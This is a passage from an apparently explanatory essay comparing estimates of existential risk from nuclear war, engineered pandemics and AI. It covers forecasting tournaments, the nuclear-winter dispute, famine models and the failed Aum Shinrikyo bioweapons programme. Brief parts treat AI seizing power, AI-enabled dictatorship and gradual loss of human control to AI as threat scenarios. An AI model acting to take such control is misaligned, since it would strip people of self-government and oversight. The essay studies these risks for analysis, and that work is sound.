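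The argument is less convincing for bystanders. Riedener mostly asks what humanity as a whole ought to do, and humanity would violate a duty not to harm if it destroyed itself. But an individual who takes no part in creating the danger seems to have fulfilled that duty already. Riedener still concludes that Christians have strong reasons to donate to work on these risks. To support this, he needs to show either that believers have reason to make other people fulfil their duties, which is a form of promotion, or that each believer is partly responsible for what humanity does.

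### The entry for person C

The table shows what C's value of freedom would lose in each outcome, for people alive today and for later generations.

| Outcome | Freedom of people alive today | Freedom of later generations |
|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe kills 10% of people | About 10% lost, more if governments keep emergency powers | Little lost if free societies survive |
| It kills 99%, and free societies recover | Nearly all lost | Reduced until the population recovers |
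| It kills 99%, and the population never recovers | Nearly all lost | Nearly all lost, even if the few survivors are free |
| It kills everyone | All lost | All lost |
| Nobody can have any more children | Some lost, as fewer people are left to do essential work | All lost |
| A permanent world dictatorship that kills nobody | Most lost | Most lost |
| People gradually lose control to AI but live comfortably | Self-government shrinks, personal choice may not | Self-government lost, personal choice uncertain |
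| A surveillance scheme that ends after 50 years | Some lost | Little or none lost |

C therefore needs separate probabilities for extinction, permanent dictatorship and lasting loss of control to AI. C should not count an AI-enabled coup separately if the estimate for permanent dictatorship already includes it.

C's virtue doesn't belong in the table, because a catastrophe that C did nothing to cause would not make C any less virtuous. C's virtue matters when C decides what to do. If C worked for a company developing dangerous AI, C might have to refuse a task or resign, even if a less careful person would take the job. And if C campaigned for stricter controls on pathogens, C could not tell voters that the risk was 10% while believing it was 1%, even if the lie would win the vote.

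## Choosing and comparing probability estimates

C has to decide which estimate to believe before giving voters an honest figure. Published estimates of what looks like the same risk can differ by a factor of a hundred, partly because people disagree about the risk and partly because they are estimating different things.

### Same event, same period, same conditions

A probability estimate often depends most on which event it covers. Superforecasters, who have forecast unusually accurately in scored tournaments, put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4% and the chance of nuclear extinction by then at 0.074%. Quoting the 4% as the chance that nuclear war will end humanity would overstate their extinction estimate by a factor of more than fifty.

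Estimates also cover different periods, such as the years to 2070, to 2100 or to 2120.

Finally, some estimates assume something that may not happen. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a survey that asked superforecasters about extinction by 2100. Their median estimate of the risk from AI was 0.225%. When they assumed that artificial general intelligence (roughly, cheap AI that can fully replace human labour) would arrive by 2070, their median for extinction was 1%. For AI experts, the figures were 2% and 6%. The higher figures are a better starting point for someone who is confident that such AI is coming.

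Most forecasts also depend on an unstated guess about policy. If a forecaster gives a low probability because they expect governments to take precautions, that estimate is not a reason to drop the precautions.

### From a century to a year

Suppose the risk is the same every year and the chance of a catastrophe over 100 years is p. The chance over n years is then

1 − (1 − p)^(n/100)

For a risk of 10% per century, this gives:

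- per decade, 1 − 0.9^0.1, or about 1.05%
- per year, 1 − 0.9^0.01, or about 0.105%

Dividing or multiplying by 10 or 100 gives nearly the same answers for small risks but is less accurate for large ones. A 50% risk per century is 6.7% per decade, not 5%, and a 1% risk per year is 63% per century, not 100%. Caplan's 5% chance that a lasting world tyranny will emerge in the next thousand years is about 0.5% per century.

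The formula fails if the risk changes over time. In 2022, superforecasters gave a 4% chance of nuclear catastrophe by 2100. At a constant rate, that implies about 0.4% by 2030, close to the 0.5% they gave. Their 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 would imply about 0.04% by 2030, but they gave 0.0001%, nearly 400 times less. They evidently expected almost all the extinction risk from AI to come after 2030. A forecast made for the right period is therefore better than a converted one, especially for AI.

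### Ord's estimates

In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord gave his best guesses for the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years. They were 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 10 from unaligned AI (roughly, AI whose goals conflict with ours). His definition of existential catastrophe includes permanent collapse or dystopia as well as extinction.

These are Ord's own judgements, and he asked readers not to treat them as objective or precise. He thought each could easily be three times too high or too low, which for AI means anything from about 3% to 30%. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, a sympathetic review, finds even this range surprisingly narrow for such a difficult subject. The review also points out that Ord doesn't say exactly what "unaligned AI" covers. It might mean only AI that seizes power for itself, or also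 AI that faithfully obeys a tyrant. Without knowing which, C could count an AI-enabled dictatorship twice or not at all.

A harsher critique, *Exaggerating the risks*, argues that Ord should give a solid argument for numbers this high. It questions whether anyone believes his figure of 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics, if that means 10,000 repeats of COVID-19 would include even one existential catastrophe. Ord could reply that a natural pandemic might be far worse than COVID-19, but he would then have to explain how.

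Ord returned to his estimates in a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*. He said the risk from nuclear war had risen, citing the war in Ukraine, a likely new arms race and a collapse in funding for work on arms reduction. He thought the picture for pandemics and AI was mixed. For example, COVID-19 had exposed weak institutions but had also shown that scientists could develop vaccines within a year. He gave no new numbers because he had mostly rounded the old ones to the nearest factor of ten, and none had moved that far.

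He also pointed out that an estimate can fall either because people have made the world safer or because they have learned that the danger was always smaller than they feared.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, was the largest attempt to get estimates from many people at once. The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, some of them specialists in one of the threats. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the results as its "gold standard" for biological catastrophes, participants first made forecasts alone and then discussed them in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the merged groups debated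 the questions and forecast again.

The institute offered prizes for good written arguments as well as for accuracy. Because the accuracy of long-range forecasts could not be checked until 2100, it also asked participants to predict the answers of the other experts and superforecasters, and scored them on how close they came. Hadshar reports some evidence that people who are good at predicting others' answers also make better short-range forecasts, but nobody knows whether the same is true of forecasts over decades.

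In the tournament, a catastrophe was an event that killed more than 10% of humans within five years. Extinction was defined as the population falling below 5,000, so the extinction forecasts could include disasters with a few survivors. The table gives the median forecasts for 2100.

| Threat | Catastrophe: domain experts | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Extinction: domain experts | Extinction: superforecasters |
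|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 8% | 4% | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3% | 0.8% | 1% | 0.01% |
| AI | 12% | 2.13% | 3% | 0.38% |
| All causes | 20% | 9% | 6% | 1% |

The experts in each of the first three rows specialize in that threat, but there were only 13 for nuclear weapons and about 30 for AI. The figures for pathogens are weaker still. The institute worried that discussion might produce dangerous ideas, so it asked about catastrophe and extinction from engineered pathogens only in surveys before and after the tournament. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that only seven biorisk experts answered the second survey, which supplied the table's pathogen figures.

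Which threat looks worst depends on whether we compare the risks of catastrophe or extinction. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. On their estimates, A should worry more about nuclear war, while someone who cares mainly about later generations should worry more about AI. The AI experts thought AI was the most likely cause of both.

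Superforecasters gave a 1% chance of extinction from all causes, but their figures for the three threats add up to less than half of that. Medians of separate questions need not add up, and some forecasters may have had other causes in mind. The answer to the question about all causes is therefore a safer total to use than the sum of the separate figures.

The tournament doesn't provide all the probabilities B and C need. It had no question about a collapse without recovery, so B would have to estimate that probability from the figures for catastrophe and a guess about whether the survivors would recover. The figures also don't cover a permanent dictatorship that kills nobody.

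### What the debate changed

In *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the institute said that few people in the tournament changed their minds, even among the most active participants and with money on offer for persuading others. The superforecasters and experts moved further apart on the probability of extinction from engineered pathogens. The superforecasters' median estimate fell about tenfold between the two surveys, while the experts' rose slightly.

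*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, says this would be puzzling if participants had been methodically weighing evidence. It makes more sense if they were looking for support for what they already believed and had little fear of soon being proved wrong. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future, and they overestimated how worried others were.

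In comments on the announcement, some participants gave more ordinary reasons for the failure to agree. Written feedback could take more than a week to arrive, and by then one participant had forgotten the details. Teammates were also mostly anonymous usernames. The lack of agreement therefore doesn't prove that better conversations would have failed.

### How the forecasts have turned out

By 2025, the answers to 38 of the shorter-range questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate. Both groups did much better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat the simple rule of assuming that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, which is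 a good reason to prefer a group's median to any one person's estimate.

Both groups underestimated progress in AI. An AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and domain experts 8.6%. Across four such measures, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

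The experts are not necessarily right about the danger from AI as well. An AI can do well on a mathematics test without being able or inclined to kill anyone, and the institute found no significant correlation between short-range accuracy and views about long-term risk. But the evidence suggests that superforecasters may have based their figures for AI on too slow a timetable. More of the forecasts can be checked in 2030.

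The institute has also run newer studies of single threats, but these cover different events and periods, so their results don't belong in the same table. *Expert Forecasts of Nuclear Risk*, for example, estimates the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045, while *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* estimates the chance in 2028 alone of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people.

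### Reasons to distrust all these numbers

Human extinction has never happened, so forecasters cannot estimate its probability by counting past cases, as insurers do for house fires. Smaller catastrophes may also have no precedent. No nuclear war has killed 10% of humanity, so many forecasters in the tournament started from a base rate of zero. Some then used the rule of three: if something has not happened in n years, one can be 95% confident that its yearly probability is below about 3/n. After 77 years without a nuclear catastrophe, the limit is 3.9% per year. This rules out very little, because a yearly risk of 3.9% would make a catastrophe by 2100 about 95% likely.

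Other forecasters started by counting Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one or two hostile uses of nuclear weapons in 77 years, or by guessing how close each Cold War near miss came to war. One team found that the choice of starting point could change the estimate tenfold or more.

Even with a longer record, estimates still depend a lot on judgement. Teams usually put the historical rate of natural epidemics that killed more than 1% of humanity at around 0.3% per year, which implies a 20% to 24% chance by 2100. The superforecasters' median estimate was 3.63%, mainly because they expected medicine to keep improving.

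People are also bad at handling very small probabilities. A comment on the tournament's announcement cites a finding that the public's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when the question asked for odds, such as "1 in 10,000", instead of percentages. This looks like anchoring, in which people stay close to numbers they have just seen. An employee of the institute replied that the effect was probably smaller for experts, who already had settled views, and for superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. That seems likely, but even an effect a thousand times smaller could change an answer a thousandfold.

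Members of the public also gave answers that were hard to reconcile. Williams reports that their median date for human extinction was 2500, but they expected only 9 billion more people to be born. At the current rate of about 130 million births per year, that many people would be born in roughly 70 years.

Specialists can anchor on each other's estimates. If a later estimate resembles Ord's, its author may have reached it independently or may have been influenced by his book.

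The participating experts were probably more worried than most people in their fields, so their medians can't be taken as the view of experts in general. The institute recruited some of them through existential risk organisations and an online forum for effective altruists. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Williams says the biorisk experts were probably more concerned than, for instance, people at a global health security conference. Their worry isn't necessarily mistaken, since someone who discovers a serious danger has a good reason to start working on it.

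The superforecasters are also an unusual group. They earned their title mostly by forecasting political and economic questions that were resolved within a year or two, and they may be too ready to assume that the world will go on as before.

### A low and a high figure for each threat

The numbers are still useful, because a person who refuses to choose a probability still has to decide whether to act and will probably rely on a vaguer guess. It is sensible to choose a low and a high figure for each threat and use both in every later step. The superforecasters' median can serve as the low figure and the domain experts' median as the high one, as long as both are for the same event. For AI, that means 0.38% and 3% for extinction, or 2.13% and 12% for a catastrophe.

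These medians are not outer limits, since about half of the superforecasters gave figures at or below their group's median and about half of the experts gave figures at or above theirs. Someone who finds Ord more convincing can use his 10% as the high figure for an existential catastrophe from AI, but should then also count the loss from the non-extinction outcomes he includes.

The disagreement matters for a decision only if the two figures lead to different choices. The person deciding then has to judge which group deserves more trust, and averaging the figures doesn't avoid that judgment. For extinction from engineered pathogens, the figures are 0.01% and 1%. Someone who thinks each is equally likely to be right should use their arithmetic mean, about 0.5%, but nearly all of that comes from the higher figure, which is based on the answers of seven people.

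## How likely nuclear war is to cause an existential catastrophe

A nuclear war would cause an existential catastrophe only if several further steps followed. The war would have to escalate until a great many cities burned. Soot from the fires would have to rise high enough to dim the sun for years, and the cold would have to ruin enough harvests to cause a worldwide famine. Civilisation would then have to collapse and never recover. The probability of the catastrophe is the probability of the war multiplied by the probability of each later step, given the steps before it.

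### The chance of a war

Luisa Rodriguez combined historical evidence, experts' views and forecasts in Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia*. She estimated a 1.1% chance per year of any nuclear war and a 0.38% chance per year of one between the US and Russia.

The engineer Martin Hellman estimated the risk of nuclear war using probabilistic risk assessment, a method from nuclear power and spaceflight for estimating the risk of an unprecedented disaster from the sequences of events that could lead to it. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes* cites his 2008 estimate of a 0.02% to 0.5% annual probability that a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis leads to a US-Russia war. In a later chapter, Hellman used a simple approach to put the risk of deterrence failing at roughly 1% per year, and said that a thorough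 assessment would need much more research.

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), from the Forecasting Research Institute, is the largest survey of specialists on nuclear risk. In it, 110 experts and 41 superforecasters estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The median estimate was 5% among experts and 1% among superforecasters.

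The table converts these and other estimates to a century, assuming a constant yearly risk.

| Source | Event | Estimate | Over a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities | Any nuclear war | 1.1% per year | 67% |
| Rethink Priorities | US-Russia nuclear war | 0.38% per year | 32% |
| Hellman (2008) | US-Russia war from a Cuba-type crisis | 0.02% to 0.5% per year | 2% to 39% |
| Metaculus, a forecasting site (2025) | At least dozens of sizeable detonations by two or more countries | 11% before 2070 | 23% |
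| Williams and colleagues, experts | At least 10 million deaths | 5% by 2045 | 22% |
| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | At least 10 million deaths | 1% by 2045 | 5% |
| Ord | Full-scale nuclear war | 5% per century | 5% |
| Shulman and Thornley | Nuclear war on about the same scale | About 3% per century | 3% |

Rodriguez and Ord could both be right if only about one in six US-Russia nuclear wars became full-scale. But the experts and superforecasters answered the same question, and their answers still differ fivefold.

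It is hard to tell from the record so far who is right. In a 2005 survey that Williams and colleagues describe, the median specialist gave a 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. None happened, but there was an 80% chance of that even if the specialists were right.

Forecasts made during a crisis can differ even more. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated a person's chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the next month. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), the highest estimate was four million times the lowest. Later that year, some commentators put the risk of nuclear war as high as 20% to 25%. Brookings' *How not to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war* suggests that some of these figures may have been inflated to put pressure on policymakers. A more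 careful forecasting project, *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, gave a 0.35% chance that a full-scale nuclear war would begin in 2022, most likely through an accident or a false alarm.

### Arms control in 2026

All these estimates predate February 2026, when New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026) reports that the treaty limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed it up to 18 inspections of the other's sites a year. The inspections stopped in 2020 because of COVID-19, and the war in Ukraine disrupted them further.

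When New START expired, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, but saw little agreement on what should come next. Russia offered to keep the warhead limits for another year and says it never got an answer. The US wants any new treaty to include China, which objects that its arsenal is much smaller. Soha's *Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát* (2026) reports that in October the Kremlin's spokesman called the lack of a treaty extremely dangerous. France plans to strengthen its arsenal and stop publishing its size.

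In November, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen. *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that they agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks and reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The declaration is welcome, but it does not restore the limits or the inspections.

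This news should not raise the estimates much. The more worried participants in the 2045 study often cited weakening arms control, so their forecasts already took some of it into account. The median participant expected summits between adversaries to make no difference to the risk, fighting between Russia and NATO to triple it, and a Chinese invasion of Taiwan to roughly double it. The median expert gave such an invasion a 25% chance by 2030. The end of New START may affect how large a war could become more than how likely one is, since nothing now limits how many strategic warheads the United States and Russia deploy.

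### From the first bomb to a full-scale war

No two countries have ever used nuclear weapons against each other, so nobody knows how often a first strike would lead to a full exchange. The experts in the 2045 study spread the risk of nuclear war fairly evenly across Russia and NATO, China and the US, the Korean Peninsula, India and Pakistan, and Israel and Iran. Several of these wars would involve far fewer weapons than one between the US and Russia, so much of the probability of nuclear war comes from wars that might kill tens of millions of people without threatening civilisation everywhere.

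The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress requested, describes four possible wars, with 1, 150, 400 and 2,000 warheads. Its committee assumed that countries would use about half their stockpiles and keep the rest to defend against other countries. Many earlier studies assumed tens of thousands of warheads, but the world now has about 12,500, down from over 70,000 in the 1980s, according to ÓhÉigeartaigh.

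### The dispute over nuclear winter

Nuclear explosions over cities could start fires that merge into firestorms and carry soot upwards. If the soot stays in the lower atmosphere, rain washes it out within days or weeks. If it reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, it can stay there for years, blocking sunlight and cooling the Earth's surface. If the cooling is severe, it is called a nuclear winter.

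Much of the argument concerns one imagined war, in which India and Pakistan each detonate fifty 15-kiloton weapons, about the size of the Hiroshima bomb. In earlier studies of this war, about 5 million tonnes of soot rose high into the atmosphere and cooled the whole planet. In 2018, Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated the fires themselves in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*. The simulated fires produced 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but the vast majority stayed below about 12 kilometres. The planet cooled much less than in the earlier studies, and the effect on global surface temperatures was not significant after the first five years. None of the simulations produced a nuclear winter.

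Reisner and colleagues also ran their climate model starting with 5 million tonnes of soot at 9 to 13 kilometres, and got results similar to the earlier ones. So the two sides mostly agree about what soot would do once it was high up, but disagree about the fires. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) compares the two sides and reaches the same conclusion.

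A third study, *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, modelled individual smoke plumes and fed the results into a global climate model. ZME Science reports that a regional nuclear war would cool the world by 1 to 1.5°C if the bombs burned dense city centres, but would have little or no effect on the climate if they burned only suburbs. The choice of targets could therefore matter as much as the number of bombs.

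The National Academies' committee found that scientists understand the climate fairly well but know much less about fires in modern cities, including how much material would burn, how rubble burns and how high the smoke would rise. The committee did no modelling of its own and did not choose between the two sides. It also left out radioactive fallout, which was outside its remit.

Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate*, notes that scientists at universities and civilian agencies have generally predicted severe climate effects, while those at nuclear weapons laboratories have doubted these predictions. He thinks the laboratories have an interest in doubting them, because a first strike is less credible if its smoke would ruin the attacker's own harvests. A scientist's employer may be a reason to check their assumptions carefully, but it doesn't show whether their estimates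 of how high smoke rises are right. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027 on how nuclear war would affect the climate.

Reisner and colleagues' result is for a hundred fairly small weapons. Even if it is right, it does not show that a war with 2,000 warheads, many of them much larger, would be equally harmless to the climate.

### How many people would starve

The best-known estimates of the famine, which ÓhÉigeartaigh cites, are from Xia and colleagues (2022). Over 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, they estimated, and over 5 billion after one between the US and Russia. The first figure is for a war with up to 500 weapons and 47 million tonnes of soot, much larger than the one Reisner and colleagues studied. The second is for a war with 4,400 weapons and 150 million tonnes of soot. In that war, the explosions would kill about 360 million people,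 and three to four years later the world's crops would provide around 90% fewer calories.

Xia and colleagues started with the soot already in the stratosphere, so their results do not help show whether a war would put it there. Their largest war also uses more than twice as many weapons as the largest in the National Academies' review. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios*, which uses the same 150 million tonnes of soot, describes that amount as only one of many possible outcomes.

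The death tolls also depend on how people respond. Xia and colleagues assumed that all international trade in food would stop, and that each country would give as many people as possible just enough to live on and the rest nothing. If the world instead shared its food equally, wasted none and ate the crops it now feeds to animals, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot. People are very unlikely to do this after a nuclear war, but the result shows that much of the famine would come from how they distribute food.

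Other omitted factors could make the famine more or less severe. Farmers might run out of fuel and fertiliser, but they might also switch to hardier crops, and people could produce food that needs little or no sunlight. *Resilient foods for preventing global famine* (García Martínez, 2025) reviews such options, but nobody has tried to feed a whole country this way in an emergency.

Shulman and Thornley report that Rodriguez expected about 5.5 billion people to starve after a US-Russia war. Shulman thinks that a severe nuclear winter is less likely, that the two countries would use fewer warheads and that emergency measures would work better, but he still expects billions of deaths.

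### Collapse and recovery

Even in Xia and colleagues' worst case, more than a billion people would still have food two years after the war. Australia would do much better than most countries because its wheat harvest would hold up. New Zealand would also suffer less, although both countries might have to cope with large numbers of refugees. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly.

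Civilisation could collapse even if many people survived. A country with enough wheat might still lack the fuel to move it or the spare parts to keep its power stations running. The National Academies' committee warns that failures could spread through finance, trade and communications, and that human behaviour makes the social consequences especially hard to predict. But if Australia kept functioning, civilisation would survive there, and Australians could help others rebuild.

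There is even less evidence about whether survivors would recover from a worldwide collapse, because humanity has never experienced one. They would have some advantages over the first farmers, such as domesticated crops, books and a lot of scrap metal. But they would have fewer easily reached deposits of coal and oil, and they might fight over what was left or face another catastrophe before they had rebuilt. A recovery that takes thousands of years seems more plausible than no recovery at all, but nobody has data to check that judgement against.

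The evidence is therefore weakest for the last step, whether a ruined civilisation would rebuild itself. Physicists can at least study burning buildings and smoke plumes, but no experiment could test recovery.

### Why Ord gives 5% and 1 in 1,000

Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at 1 in 1,000 and the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at 5%. Together, these estimates imply that a full-scale war would have only about a 2% chance of permanently destroying humanity's prospects.

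The gap is this wide because, as Shulman and Thornley point out, a war from which humanity recovers is not an existential catastrophe, even if recovery takes many millennia. Such a war could kill 5 billion people and destroy most of the world's cities.

Some invented numbers show how the gap could arise. Suppose a full-scale war has a 50% chance of causing a severe nuclear winter and famine, which then have a 20% chance of causing a worldwide collapse, from which there is a 20% chance that humanity never recovers. Then the probability of an existential catastrophe is

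5% × 50% × 20% × 20% = 0.1%

If only 5% of full-scale wars caused a severe winter, the result would fall to 1 in 10,000. If survivors of a collapse had only an even chance of recovering, it would rise to 1 in 400. Small disagreements can compound, since doubling each of the last three probabilities would make the result eight times higher.

Survivors of the worst nuclear winters would have the least left to rebuild with, so an estimate of recovery after an average war would be too optimistic for them. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that a war might cause a collapse without a nuclear winter, by destroying enough of the world's industry.

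The superforecasters' median forecasts in the tournament imply that about one nuclear catastrophe in 54 would cause extinction, and the experts' medians imply about one in 15. Both groups therefore agreed with Ord that humanity would survive the great majority of nuclear catastrophes, although the tournament counted smaller wars than he did.

### What the gap means for A, B and C

For A, nearly all the loss from nuclear war comes from wars that humanity survives. Suppose a full-scale war would kill 5 billion of the 8 billion people alive today and A's family ran the average risk. They would lose about 147 of their 235 remaining years, or all 235 if everyone died. In fifty such wars, 49 of which humanity recovered from and one of which killed everyone, about 97% of the family's losses would come from the 49. (A family in Chicago would probably do much worse than average, and one in Perth much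 better.)

The 2045 study's estimates of 1% and 5% are therefore more useful to A than Ord's 1 in 1,000, and they cover years when most of A's family can expect to be alive.

For B, most of the expected loss from a full-scale nuclear war comes from the chance that it ends humanity's learning for good. If that chance is 2%, and the war otherwise causes only the 0.1% loss from delay, the expected loss is about 2.1%, roughly 95% of it from the 2% chance. B's legacy is more fragile than humanity's learning, because survivors could rediscover chemistry without ever finding B's notes.

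C's hopes for free people in later generations also depend mostly on recovery, but the kind of society that recovers matters to C too. The National Academies' committee mentions that governments might restrict civil liberties after a nuclear war. If the survivors rebuilt science and industry under a dictatorship that never ended, B might lose very little and C nearly everything.

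## How likely bioterrorism is to cause an existential catastrophe

Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, but a small group, or even one person, might be able to start a pandemic. Bioterrorism is the deliberate use of disease by people who are not acting for a government. An engineered pathogen could also come from a state weapons programme, or escape from a laboratory whose scientists meant no harm.

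These sources overlap. The 1979 anthrax leak from a Soviet weapons facility was an accident within a state programme. In 2001 somebody posted anthrax to politicians and journalists in the US, killing five people, and the main suspect worked at an army laboratory.

Most published estimates don't separate bioterrorism from other causes. Ord's 1 in 30 is for engineered pandemics however they start, and so are the tournament's figures of 0.01% and 1% for extinction. Other forecasts are for "human-caused" epidemics. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, defines these to include accidents. Quoting these numbers as the risk of bioterrorism therefore overstates it.

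### Why terrorists have failed so far

To cause a global catastrophe, terrorists would have to want one and have the skill to make a suitable pathogen. They would also have to get the materials without the police noticing, release a disease that kept spreading, and do all this faster than doctors and governments could respond.

*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) cites a count of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, of which only the 2001 anthrax letters killed anyone.

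The most extensive known attempt at bioterrorism was by Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, came to believe that the cult should hasten the apocalypse. Yuki, Hough and colleagues (2011) interviewed some of the cult's former leaders for *Aum Shinrikyo*, a study of its weapons. Bleek draws on their work in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* to explain why the biological weapons failed.

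The cult spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons, and the head of its biological programme had done doctoral studies in virology. In 1990 and 1993 its members released large amounts of material in and around Tokyo, but they don't seem to have made anybody ill. They had probably never obtained a harmful strain, partly because they avoided legitimate suppliers for fear of being traced. Bleek thinks that even with one, they would have struggled to grow it, spread it and avoid infecting themselves.

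Much of what they lacked was skill that people learn by doing. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes Richard Danzig, who led the study, as saying that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a trained person can make chemical weapons by following a recipe. The cult eventually killed people with nerve gas, most famously on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Asahara concluded from the failures that Americans had exaggerated the threat of bioterrorism to trick groups like his into wasting their time.

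Neither biological agent that the cult seriously pursued normally spreads from person to person, so even a successful attack could not have started a pandemic. It is also unclear how many people the cult wanted to kill. Millett and Snyder-Beattie say that it wanted human extinction, but Bleek reports that at one stage its members expected to survive the apocalypse. A few people have openly wanted everyone dead, including an environmental group that called for killing humanity with engineered viruses, but none of them has come close to having the means.

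Bleek finds it reassuring that a rich and determined group with trained scientists failed completely. But the group was also careless and impatient, and Bleek is concerned that a later group might not be.

Past warnings are also a reason to be cautious about predictions of attacks. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) recalls that after the cult's attacks, senior public figures predicted a mass-casualty attack with a weapon of mass destruction within five or ten years. In a 2005 survey, experts gave a 50% chance of some chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years. Nothing on the scale that people feared has happened. But this is mostly because such weapons have been hard to make, and that could change.

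### Estimates of extinction

*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports best guesses from participants in a 2008 conference in Oxford about the worst engineered pandemic before 2100. The median chances were 30% that it would kill at least a million people, 10% that it would kill at least a billion and 2% that it would kill everyone. Sandberg and Bostrom advise treating the results with caution. Like the tournament's experts, the participants were probably more worried than most, and the survey left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero.

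Millett and Snyder-Beattie used this survey as one of three models. Another started from a risk assessment of research on potential pandemic pathogens, which put the yearly chance that an accident in the US starts a global pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1%. They doubled this to include deliberate misuse and multiplied it by four to include other countries. Then they assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would cause an existential catastrophe, a figure they admit is somewhat arbitrary.

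Their remaining model extrapolates from past attacks and wars. In attacks with biological and chemical weapons, each tenfold increase in deaths has made an attack about three times rarer. If this pattern continues all the way up, the share of attacks that kill more than 5 billion people is

(5 billion)^(−0.5) ≈ 0.0014%

Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed one attack a year and a 10% chance that a disaster of this size would lead to extinction. These assumptions give an extinction risk of 0.00014% a year, or 0.014% a century. A similar calculation for biological warfare gives about 0.005% a century.

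| Source | Causes included | Outcome | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Any engineered pandemic | Existential catastrophe in 100 years | 3.3% |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Any engineered pandemic | Extinction by 2100 | 2% |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie | Research accidents and misuse | Existential catastrophe in 100 years | 0.00016% to 0.008% |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie | Terrorism | Extinction in 100 years | 0.014% |
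| Millett and Snyder-Beattie | Biological warfare | Extinction in 100 years | 0.005% |

The lower figures start from data on much smaller events, so they are less objective than they look. The terrorism model also treats every attack as if it killed at least one person. Only one of the 42 recorded incidents did, so correcting this alone would cut the result about fortyfold. On the other hand, Millett and Snyder-Beattie point out that models based on the past leave out their main worry, that technology may make such weapons much easier to build.

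### The terrorists' share

Millett and Snyder-Beattie's figures imply that terrorism accounts for nearly three-quarters of the extinction risk from deliberate attacks, but only about 6% after the correction for harmless attacks. The tournament gives another way to estimate the share. Williams reports that superforecasters expected 0.038 biological attacks by terrorists and 0.15 by states by 2050 that would each kill more than 100,000 people, so terrorists would be responsible for about a fifth of such attacks.

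If bioterrorism's share is a fifth, Ord's 1 in 30 becomes 1 in 150, and the tournament experts' 1% chance of extinction becomes 0.2%. If its share is three-quarters, they become 1 in 40 and 0.75%. These figures are upper bounds for each share, because the splits leave out accidents.

They also assume that terrorists' share is the same for extinction as for smaller disasters. States have more money and better laboratories, so they are better able to make the worst pathogens, but a weapon that would kill their own citizens is of little use to them. Someone who wants everybody dead has no such reason to hold back, so terrorists' share may be larger for extinction than for attacks that kill 100,000 people. But a state could lose control of a pathogen it never intended to release.

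### How AI might change the risk

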